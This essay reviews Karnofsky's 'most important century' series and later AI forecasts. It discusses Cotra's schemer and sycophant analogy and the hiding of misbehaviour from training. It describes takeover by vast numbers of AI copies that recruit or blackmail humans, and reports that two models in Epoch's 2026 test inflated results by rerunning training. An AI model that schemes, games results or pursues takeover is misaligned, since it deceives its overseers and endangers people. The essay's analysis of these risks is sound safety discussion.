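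Karnofsky believes digital people would be conscious, and adapts an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers. If surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time with devices that respond to signals in exactly the same way, your mind would end up running on electronics. Your behaviour would never change, so you would never remark that your experience was fading. Robert Long (2022), in *Digital people*, contrasts this argument with Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that the chemical and biological details of the brain are essential to what it does. On that view, a silicon device could not simply replace a neuron, so the thought experiment assumes what is in dispute.

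The economic argument holds even if digital people feel nothing, because they could still work and invent. The moral stakes would then be lower, although digital people would still decide how biological humans lived.

Karnofsky acknowledges that nobody knows how to make a digital person and that neuroscience is nowhere near ready. He expects digital people within decades only if advanced AI speeds up research first. In his account, they are therefore a likely result of the explosion and unlikely to be its cause.

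### The second weak point: lock-in

"Lock-in" means that some feature of a society, such as who rules it or which religion dominates, stays fixed for perhaps billions of years. Karnofsky mentioned it in the first post of the series and discussed it mainly in the post on digital people. Rulers of digital people could program a virtual world to reset itself whenever anyone threatened to change the government. The same method could permanently protect human rights, but he found the general idea disturbing. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (November 2021), he called his earlier treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and tried to improve on it.

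Karnofsky asked why past dictators had failed to make their regimes permanent. They could not watch everybody, they eventually died, new generations replaced their subjects, and droughts or other natural events upset their plans. Advanced technology could weaken all these sources of change, especially in a society of digital people who never age. A society could avoid this kind of lock-in only by continuing to reject it, because choosing it for even a few years might make it permanent.

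Competition is harder to remove. The blog Overcoming Bias had objected that rival societies would still threaten one another, and that the winners would be beings who did almost nothing but work. A commenter there compared digital workers to dairy cows that a farmer could photocopy, since an owner who can replace them instantly has no reason to treat them well. Karnofsky replied that competition might also end. The first country with PASTA could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology within months, the great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might prove easy to defend.

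He then described three possible futures, in which governments lock in what they like, competition fills the galaxy with the most aggressive and productive beings, or people deliberately preserve freedom and unpredictability. He argued that if what happens this century determines which future we get, this century is the most important one regardless of the outcome. But almost any outcome would then fit the claim, so the argument depends mainly on the premise that the future will be decided this century. The third future also weakens his point about societies that keep having to reject lock-in, since a society might reject it once and for all by protecting openness.

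Karnofsky considered the doubt about lock-in the less serious of the two weak points, because even without lock-in, this century could be humanity's last chance to shape the handover to whatever comes next. A gap in automation would be more serious, because advanced AI might then not change the world very quickly or very much.

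## The forecast of transformative AI this century, and how it has fared

The first four posts of the series describe what might follow if some technology could do the work of human minds. In the fifth, *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky called this technology PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He explained that this automation might come from a single system or from a large collection of specialized ones.

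Discussions of advanced AI more often concern "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence", meaning a machine that can match people at more or less everything. Karnofsky thought the debate over general intelligence raised unnecessary questions, and that something narrower, PASTA, would be enough to make this the most important century. A machine that could run a chemistry department would count even if it could not tell a joke or look after a toddler. Within science and technology, however, PASTA has to do nearly everything, including the dull and physical work, which is why the objection about full automation matters so much.

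### How such a system might learn the wrong goal

Karnofsky explained machine learning by comparing two chess programs. Programmers wrote Deep Blue's rules by hand, including how many points a captured queen is worth. AlphaZero started with random moves and played against itself a huge number of times. After each game, it slightly adjusted the connections in its neural network to get better at recognizing which positions lead to a win.

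He then imagined a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". The moves would include downloading papers and designing experiments, and a panel of people would score the results. He considered this version wildly impractical, and instead expected companies to train some systems to write papers, others to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and others to manage the rest. Each product would earn its own revenue, and eventually a set of them could do everything that used to require a scientist.

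Nobody would know what these systems were aiming at. AlphaZero, for example, contains a vast set of numbers and no instruction to control the center of the board. If training rewards a system for advancing technology, and gaining control of more electricity often leads to a reward, the system might start to pursue electricity for its own sake. Its makers might not notice until it was very powerful. Karnofsky compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced many who care more about status or enjoyment.

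Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed the worry in *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard With Modern Deep Learning*, the guest post on Cold Takes that comes next in the collected edition. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no trusted grown-up to help. Some applicants are saints, who want what is best for the child. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Others are schemers, who want the company for themselves and will behave well until they have it. All three kinds can pass the child's tests, because the adults understand the tests better than the child does.

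In the analogy, the child stands for the people who train an AI system, and hiring stands for training, which favors whatever behavior scores well. Cotra also gives a more ordinary example, in which every training picture of some object shows the same shape in the same color. A network may learn the color when its makers meant it to learn the shape, and they will find out only when it is shown one without the other. A very capable system could similarly learn something its makers didn't intend. It might learn to produce results that look good to the person grading them, or it might acquire some other aim and see that cooperating during training is the best way to keep it.

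The analogy shows why good test results would not settle the matter. It doesn't show how many applicants are schemers, and Cotra acknowledged that researchers disagree on this. The optimists think that ordinary training will mostly produce saints, or that people can use weaker AI systems to check stronger ones.

### The probabilities

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his post on the burden of proof, Karnofsky gave "more than a 10% chance" that something "PASTA-like enough" to count as transformative AI would exist by 2036, "a ~50% chance" by 2060, and "a ~2/3 chance" by 2100.

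Karnofsky's case for the most important century depends on two more steps. If such AI arrives, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that digital people, misaligned AI or something else would soon replace humans as we know them as the main force in the world. If that happens, he gave at least a 50 percent chance that the new main force would be able to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilization lasting billions of years. Multiplying the 2/3 chance that such AI arrives by 1/2 and 1/2 gives 17 percent. If the last two chances were two thirds each, the product would be 30 percent. These results are reasonably consistent with his overall estimate of a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another".

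### The odds against any one century

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had already argued against claims of this kind in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* He asks whether we live at the most influential time, when an altruist's resources can do the most good for the long-run future. He argues that we should start out thinking this extremely unlikely, since so many other times could be the most influential, and that the arguments for our own time are too weak to overcome that low initial probability. If he is right, some altruists should perhaps save their money for a more influential time.

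Karnofsky restated the objection more simply, in a form he said was close to his own biggest past doubt. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. But Karnofsky himself talks about civilizations lasting billions of years, or tens of millions of centuries, which brings the chance below 1 in 10 million.

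It takes a lot of evidence to get from there to 1 in 5, a figure inside his range. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 1 in 10 million means odds of about 0.0000001, and 1 in 5 means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The evidence therefore has to multiply the odds by 2.5 million. (For 15 percent the figure is about 1.8 million, and for 30 percent about 4.3 million.)

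For comparison, if a medical test comes out positive for 99 percent of sick people and 1 percent of healthy people, a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 99. Three independent positive results multiply the odds by about 970,000, which is less than half the factor the objection requires, and few arguments about the future of technology provide evidence as strong as one such result.

Karnofsky replied that this century is visibly unusual. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, we are among the earliest people, and the decisive event he has in mind, the launch of a galaxy-wide civilization, probably happens early. He thought it reasonable to expect a launch within the next 100,000 years, or to give it a 10 percent chance within the next 10,000. Either way, the chance of a launch in a given century is about 1 in 1,000.

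This accounts for most of the required increase in the odds, and the arithmetic is sound. Suppose there will be 10 million centuries and the launch is certain to fall within the first 1,000. A century picked at random has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that early, so learning that we are early multiplies the odds of a launch in our century by 10,000. Evidence that multiplies those odds by another 250 would raise the probability to 1 in 5. Karnofsky acknowledged this remaining gap, which he put at roughly 100-fold.

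Karnofsky based his forecast partly on the history of AI. Tom Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" builds on the old puzzle of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of N days. Laplace's formula puts the chance at (N + 1)/(N + 2). If each year without transformative AI counts as one sunrise, the 65 years from 1956 to 2021 imply a 66/81 chance that the next 15 years will also pass without it, and so about a 19 percent chance that it will arrive by 2036.

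That is too generous, because the same formula implies a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. Davidson started from a much lower chance. He also measured effort by researchers and computing power, and the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made on those measures. His best guesses for the chance of artificial general intelligence were 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. Combined with Karnofsky's two later steps, the 20 percent figure gives a 5 percent chance that this is the most important century.

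| Starting point | Chance for this century | How much evidence must multiply the odds to reach 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any century in a future of billions of years | 1 in 10 million | 2.5 million |
| Any century in the next 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 250 |
| Effort on AI so far, with Karnofsky's two later steps | 1 in 20 | About 5 |

So the burden of proof depends almost entirely on what one compares this century with. I think Karnofsky is right that 1 in 10 million is the wrong place to start, since we clearly live near the beginning of technological civilization. The figure of 1 in 20 is much easier to dispute because it relies on his two probabilities of at least 50 percent, which are judgements rather than base rates. A reader who put each at 10 percent would get 1 in 500.

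His other signs that the century is special are weaker than they look. He points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, that this growth cannot last, and that science may have advanced more in the last five centuries than in all the time before. These facts have largely the same cause, so they are not independent evidence. They also don't favour this century over its neighbours, since someone writing in 1950 could have cited rapid growth, nuclear weapons and the first computers. The forecast about AI is the main reason to single out the 21st century from the few centuries around it.

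If a vast number of people will live after us, it is also very surprising to find ourselves among the first. Some philosophers take this as evidence that the future will not be so long, while others reject this kind of reasoning. Anyone who accepts the argument no longer has to start from odds of 1 in 10 million, but also has to give up much of the enormous future that made the century seem important.

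Karnofsky addressed two more familiar objections in the same post. One is that growth in rich countries has been stagnating, whereas it should already be speeding up if a transformative technology is close. He found this reasonable and said it made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036, though much longer economic history made him doubt that steady growth was normal. The other is that enthusiasts have always thought human-level AI was imminent. An Open Philanthropy review of past forecasts found that this optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems" for narrow commercial tasks. That history is a reason for some caution, but it shows one period of overconfidence rather than a long record of failed predictions.

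### Looking for a trend

In the next post, *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky asks whether anyone could see transformative AI coming. He compares the problem to heating water on a stove. Water at 150 degrees Fahrenheit isn't bubbling, but someone who knows it was at 70 earlier and boils at 212 can predict that it will. Similarly, in January 2020 there were few COVID-19 cases and hospitals were quiet, but cases were growing at an alarming rate.

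Progress toward transformative AI is hard to measure. Karnofsky did not expect AI to advance in what he called the "polite" way, passing a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to a PhD and a Nobel Prize. Programs could beat any human at chess well before they could reliably tell cats from dogs. AI might instead match the abilities of insects, then mice, then monkeys, in which case it would show little sign of scientific ability until near the end. Or it might do whatever a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on. His friends in AI research disagreed about whether a new result was a huge step or a minor one.

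He therefore turned to a survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2017. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave about a 20 percent chance by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and 70 percent by 2100, very close to Karnofsky's own forecast. But other respondents, asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, gave a median of about 2138, nearly 80 years later. The median for automating AI research was about 2104, even though AI research is one of the tasks covered by the first question. Karnofsky concluded that the researchers had not thought very hard about the questions, and described the survey as consistent with his view but perhaps not very informative. That seems right, so the close match is only weak evidence for his forecast.

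Karnofsky relied most on the forecast in Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. She used the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computation would be needed to train a transformative system, and assumed that better algorithms would gradually reduce that amount. She then estimated how fast computing would become cheaper and how much developers would be willing to spend. Transformative AI becomes likely around when developers can afford the training, and because every input is uncertain, the possible dates span a wide range. In Karnofsky's summary, the report gives about even odds by 2055. In a later post for sceptical readers, he explained that he used the method to put bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it.

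In the last forecasting post, Karnofsky argued that his claims neither contradicted an expert consensus nor had the support of one, because no field of experts studied the question. Outside experts, including Benjamin Jones, had reviewed most of the key reports. He thought it was a mistake to ignore a claim just because it lacked a robust consensus. His argument is a persuasive reason to investigate, but a weaker reason to trust particular percentages, because it would take a field with a record of similar forecasts to show whether these methods work.

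### Longer tasks and faster research

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks a model can complete about half the time. This is fairly close to the progression from one-second to ten-second tasks that Karnofsky had imagined, at least for programming. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model behind the original ChatGPT could manage tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 tasks of 4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 tasks of 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, more than ten doublings from the original ChatGPT model in a little over three years.

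The measure is now running out of long tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In January she predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

In the autumn of 2026 METR examined whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It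 found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Open Philanthropy started its worldview investigations so that a distrustful outsider could check the reasoning, but an outsider mostly can't check the reasoning in this assessment. Both organizations also employ people connected to the series. Cotra now works at METR, though she had no part in the assessment, and Karnofsky works at Anthropic.

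Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In a securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's models may plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

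Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers, because progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if both had been contributing equally, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, or 2.5 times as fast if methods had been contributing twice as much as compute. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

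But researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experimental compute matter equally, progress rises with the square root of each, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster through labor alone takes 4 to 9 times as much of it. Since ideas also get harder to find, she settles on roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The two figures are close, but hers depends on the model's assumptions, and the staff are estimating their own productivity gains.

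### What the models still could not do alone

A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had tested whether models could carry out a whole research project without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. The task was to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

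Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it, but the method also slowed training, and after Epoch corrected for this the figure was 15 percent. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older techniques. Fable's method brought no improvement. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still could not fully match its result, so a lack of ideas was only part of the problem.

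Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their reasoning shows that they recognized what this would do, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open whether this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the cause, it looks much like the behavior of Cotra's sycophant, which learns to satisfy the grader. It also means a person has to check everything, which offsets some of the benefit of automated research.

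The Epoch test doesn't contradict METR's assessment. METR estimated how much faster a company moves when skilled people use AI, while Epoch tested what AI can do without them. Epoch also tested only one discovery, and Anthropic's staff have stronger models that nobody outside the company can use. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still "far from automating AI R&D" and that progress has been exceptionally fast.

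In mathematics, AI already does work that only the best researchers could do before. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is roughly 100 years of continuous work for a single agent. This illustrates what Karnofsky meant by copying minds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that in November a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run. A proof of the Riemann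 hypothesis, also found with AI, appeared the same month.

Mathematics suits current AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. A system can try an enormous number of approaches and keep only what works, without waiting for laboratory experiments.

By December 2026, a good part of PASTA existed. AI could write most of the software that research needs, prove major theorems, and work in large teams of copies. The feedback loop had started in AI research, though people were still part of it. AI could not yet be trusted to choose a research question, run the project and report honestly on the outcome. Almost none of this evidence covers the physical side of PASTA, such as running chemistry experiments or building factories and robots.

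Much of the remaining disagreement is about that physical side. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI now expect general AI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the real world. As a test, she asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields like batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers in 2028. If the answer is two or three, the series described the coming decades badly, even if AI arrives sooner than it predicted.

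### The forecasts of 2021 and 2026

Forecasters have changed their views a great deal since the series, beginning with Cotra. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she brought her median date for transformative AI forward to about 2040. After METR's assessment, she calculated that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, implies superintelligence within a year. This is not quite a prediction, but readers of the 2021 posts would not have expected her to publish it five years later.

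The most aggressive published forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a very fast takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather keep its AI systems than the best human researchers in the world. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that their update went in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting.

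| Forecast | What has to arrive | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI close enough to PASTA to be transformative | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 50% by about 2040 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
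| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The rows are not directly comparable. A superhuman AI researcher automates one field, and even AI that could do all white-collar work would leave out the physical part of PASTA. All the November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, though Lifland and colleagues think companies and governments should. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, whom Karnofsky credited in 2021 as one of the sources of his ideas, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

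The newest dates call for caution, partly because the forecasters were largely reacting to the same partly redacted report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their estimates have also swung back and forth. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. By November, they and their colleagues put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their own model had given this at most a 4 percent chance, which suggests that the model was missing something and might still be.

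Still, the errors since 2021 have mostly been in expecting progress to be too slow. Karnofsky was especially doubtful that transformative AI would arrive before 2036, but many of the people closest to the subject now expect it by then. His "more than 10%" was a minimum, so an early arrival would not prove him wrong, but it would make his even odds of arrival by 2060 look much too low. People who thought in 2021 that he was exaggerating the speed of AI progress have done considerably worse.

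Even if this evidence made it certain that transformative AI would arrive before 2100, his probability that we live in the most important century would rise only from 17 percent to 25 percent. That probability is the product of three chances, and only the first would change, from two thirds to 1. The other two concern what would be in charge afterwards and whether it could create a civilization that stays stable for billions of years, and neither METR nor anyone else has a way to measure them.

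## What the series asked readers to do (2021–2023)

A reader who accepted all of Karnofsky's probabilities would still not know what to do about them. He addressed that question in the last two posts of the series, in September 2021, but his answer was much less definite than his forecasts.

Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century* ranks four ways the handover from today's humans to some new main force might go. The worst is misaligned AI. Next comes what Karnofsky calls "Adversarial Technological Maturity", in which people can copy digital people or obedient AI systems without limit, and rival countries race to multiply and expand. That could lead to war, or to one person's permanent rule over much of the galaxy. In the third, which is better, countries negotiate in advance, perhaps agreeing on how many digital people each can create and where in space they can live.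 In the best, people put off every irreversible step until they have decided together what they want the future to be. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this period of deciding the "Long Reflection".

### Caution and competition

Karnofsky thought people who took the "most important century" idea seriously tended to adopt one of two frames. In the "caution" frame, which follows from his ranking, the worst outcomes come from haste and recklessness, so everyone has an interest in slowing down. In the "competition" frame, who gets PASTA first matters most, because that government or company will make many of the crucial decisions afterwards.

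| | Caution | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | A rushed transition that is bad for everyone | The wrong people in charge of the transition |
| Pace of AI development | Discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI | Speed up work in less authoritarian countries, or at companies with wise leaders |
| Publishing research | Think through the consequences before publishing or scaling up | Back the people likely to decide well what to publish and what to keep secret |
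| Foreign relations | Build trust between the major powers | Often adversarial |

The same action can therefore look helpful under one frame and harmful under the other. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI gave the funder influence over OpenAI and also helped pay for OpenAI's work on the technology.

The frames don't always conflict. Karnofsky noted that a cautious person might want one country to hurry now, so that it has a big enough lead to take its time later. He gave serious weight to both frames, but feared that most people would overrate competition. He thought that helping the good guys win is more exciting than preventing an impersonal disaster, that people are too sure who the good guys are, that speeding up a favourite company can be lucrative, and that misaligned AI sounds like *The Terminator*. These are reasons to suspect people's motives for choosing competition,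 but they don't show that the choice is wrong. For that, he relied on his view that misaligned AI and an adversarial scramble are much worse than the other outcomes.

Karnofsky thought the choice depended heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, a race is close to suicidal, but if it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it as they wish. Specialists disagreed widely about the risk. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from under 5 percent to over 95 percent, with answers almost everywhere in between. Even easy alignment would not be enough to justify competition, though, because countries with perfectly obedient AI could still end up in the adversarial scramble that Karnofsky ranked second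 worst.

### Actions that seemed worth taking anyway

Karnofsky listed a few things he considered "robustly helpful" whichever frame was right: technical alignment research, research on open strategic questions, making governments and societies "well, nicer", and increasing the number of people who shared his basic concerns, especially at AI companies and in government.

Alignment research is probably the least controversial item on the list. Karnofsky's first example, in 2021, was using human feedback to train AI systems to summarize text. In 2023 he still valued work of this kind, but told 80,000 Hours that he was less excited about alignment research that companies need to sell their products, because they would do it anyway. He also said that many people believe almost all alignment research is useless or harmful.

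Although Karnofsky headed a large funder, he told readers that nobody could send even $1 trillion "to the right place" and then stop worrying about alignment. This matches his view at the time that Open Philanthropy needed people more than money.

The final post, *Call to Vigilance*, asks readers to be vigilant, in place of the usual call to action. Karnofsky wrote that he felt "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance", and he did not want readers to rush to "do something" and then move on. He asked them to take any robustly good action open to them and otherwise prepare, for example by learning about AI or national security, moving their careers in a relevant direction, or meeting people with the same interests. He recommended the effective altruism community for meeting such people.

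Karnofsky did have one immediate request, which was that interested readers describe themselves on a short form. He explained that in his day job he often needed to find a particular kind of person, "perhaps to fill a job opening with a grantee". This request, at the end of the series, is clear evidence that he hoped the posts would help Open Philanthropy and its grantees find potential recruits, but it doesn't show that anyone got a job this way. In June 2024 he added a note directing readers to a census by 80,000 Hours, which he said was more likely to be actively used than his own form.

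### How AI could win by numbers

Karnofsky conceded in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that the original series "had relatively little to say about what we can do today". So he began a second series, which focused on misaligned AI and then turned to practical advice.

Its first step was to show that AI could overpower humanity without being any smarter than people. Earlier writers, Bostrom among them, had imagined a superintelligence that invents irresistible weapons or manipulates anyone it talks to. Karnofsky thought this possible but unnecessary. Developers need far more computing power to train a large AI system than to run it, and once training ends, the computers are free. The number of copies they can then run for a year is roughly

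copies = computing power used in training ÷ computing power needed to run one copy for a year.

Karnofsky estimated that there could be several hundred million copies of a human-level AI, using figures from Cotra's report on biological anchors and assuming that such AI arrives around 2036. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The feedback loop described in the original series could then increase the number of copies further.

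Karnofsky argued that people might not be able to stop dangerous AI systems by switching the computers off. The systems might recruit or blackmail human allies to rent property and servers for them, or pretend to do a company's work while using its servers for their own plans. By then people might also have put them in charge of factories, vehicles and weapons. He thought that having AI in the hands of many companies and governments, so that none could dominate, would not help if the AI systems cooperated with one another against people.

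The argument depends on the post's assumption that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate to do it. Karnofsky said openly that he was assuming this and left the reasons for later posts. The arithmetic does remove one popular reason for dismissing the danger, the doubt that anything can be vastly more intelligent than a person.

### How a catastrophe could come by small steps

The later posts had to explain why developers would not notice the problem and fix it. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes in January 2023, explains this through a story. Karnofsky meant the story to help readers picture the danger, and he warned that its details would almost certainly be wrong.

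At first, companies use AI for things like customer service. It gives false information or insults people, so the companies train it not to, and the complaints become rare. A few years later, AI systems do much of the research. Some fake data to make their new algorithms look better, and others steal money they were supposed to earn. Companies again train them against the misbehaviour they catch, and the number of incidents falls. But this training also rewards systems for not getting caught. Eventually AI runs a large part of the economy, and the systems that have been waiting for an opportunity take over.

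As with Cotra's job applicants, good results don't prove that an AI system is safe, because fewer incidents may only mean that it has become better at hiding its misbehaviour. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping programme. He adds the King Lear problem, after the king whose daughters were loving while he was deciding their inheritance but treated him with contempt once they had it. Developers similarly can't test how an AI system will behave once it no longer depends on their approval.

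In one long exchange, a worried employee suggests more safety research, tighter security or asking the government for regulation, and a colleague replies each time that competitors will get ahead. Neither is a villain, and the colleague's fear of less cautious companies is reasonable. Some of the story has since become less hypothetical, as the inflated results in Epoch AI's 2026 test show.

Karnofsky did not think the argument about misalignment was "anywhere near watertight". Even if training worked as intended, he expected serious dangers, such as an authoritarian government stealing a leading model, weapons that nobody could defend against, or digital people owned by their creators.

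### Advice for workers, companies and governments

In February 2023 Karnofsky published separate posts for each of these audiences. *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, on Cold Takes, is the most practical. In it he recommended alignment research and "threat assessment", in which researchers build small deceptive systems to learn how deception arises and whether safety methods remove it, much as medical researchers give mice cancer to study the disease. He thought one more good person in information security might help as much as one more in alignment, and that security was easier to enter because people can learn it in other industries. He also covered government, politics and forecasting.

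Karnofsky was less sure about taking an ordinary job at an AI company. An employee might help a careful company succeed, or might just bring dangerous AI closer, and he found the second view "pretty reasonable". He was firmer that readers should find a suitable job and work about as hard as they would at any other, because those who concluded that they must give up holidays and hobbies for the sake of humanity were likely to damage their health and judgement.

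In the Cold Takes post *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky asked companies to put more into safety and security than the market requires and to publish fewer exciting demonstrations. He also asked them to prepare for situations where the safe decision would lose money. A company could choose a legal form that frees its directors from serving only shareholders, pick investors who would accept such a decision, and settle in advance what evidence would make it stop training larger models. He preferred these commitments to be non-binding, since nobody could foresee the circumstances well enough. But a company can drop a non-binding promise just when keeping it becomes expensive. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife held equity in Anthropic and OpenAI.

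His advice to governments was mostly to wait. In the Cold Takes post *How major governments can help with the most important century*, he wrote that early action made him nervous because governments find it hard to abandon rules that no longer make sense and are too inclined to compete. He suggested that they hire knowledgeable people, fund alignment research, help companies with security, and gather intelligence on AI in other countries, partly to avoid racing against a rival that doesn't exist.

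Karnofsky had also told companies generally not to try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. In a LessWrong comment on his post, Sam Ward agreed with nearly everything else but objected that the technology industry's habit of playing down government was a poor fit for AI this powerful. Ward had a point, because someone would eventually have to enforce the safety standards Karnofsky hoped for on companies that didn't adopt them voluntarily.

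### The four-part plan

Karnofsky brought the advice together in an interview that 80,000 Hours published on July 31, 2023. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) presents it as a "playbook" with the same four parts he had listed at the end of his January story.

| Part | How it would help | A difficulty he discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Makes AI systems less likely to pursue aims of their own, and shows how serious the danger is | Researchers disagree about which work is useful |
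| Standards and monitoring | Tests find dangerous abilities, and developers stop until they can show that a system is safe | Cautious companies may slow down while others race ahead |
| A successful, careful AI company | Uses its money, influence and best models to reduce risk | It has to compete to stay relevant, which leaves everyone less time |
| Information security | Makes it harder to steal a model and retrain it for other purposes | Keeping out a determined government is extremely hard |

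The plan draws on both frames. Standards are meant to let every company be cautious at once by making safety a condition of doing business. Karnofsky thought a few leading companies could adopt them first, and that peer pressure and regulation might bring in the others. The third part is a form of competition because it matters only if the careful company is leading the field or close to it.

Wiblin objected that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had supporters who wanted that company to lead, and that if good people joined all three, they might just speed everything up. Karnofsky agreed that it was a "really tough situation", but replied that all three might be better than the alternatives, and that if talented people judged the companies even slightly accurately, the better company would get more of them. That would strengthen the better company relative to the other two, but it does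 not address the worry about overall speed. He reminded listeners that he was married to Anthropic's president, and said they shouldn't trust him if he recommended a particular company.

In his view, none of the four parts has to work perfectly, because humanity might survive partly by luck. AI systems of roughly human ability might be safe enough to use for a while, and huge numbers of copies could then do the equivalent of thousands of years of alignment research in a few months. Wiblin summed up the objection, which is that we would be asking "agents that we don't trust to make themselves trustworthy". Karnofsky said there was a lot to hate about the idea but that it could work. If so, even a security measure that delays a theft by a few months is worth having.

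### The advice and the grants

Much of this advice led readers towards organizations that Open Philanthropy already paid for. Karnofsky was open about it. The jobs post of February 10, 2023, contains these examples, with the connections he disclosed there:

| Advice | Example he gave | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Do alignment research at a nonprofit | Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research | Both grantees, with Karnofsky on both boards |
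| Do alignment research at a university | The Steinhardt lab at Berkeley | Grantee |
| Do alignment research at an AI company | Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI | OpenAI a former grantee; his wife was president of Anthropic and held shares in it and OpenAI |
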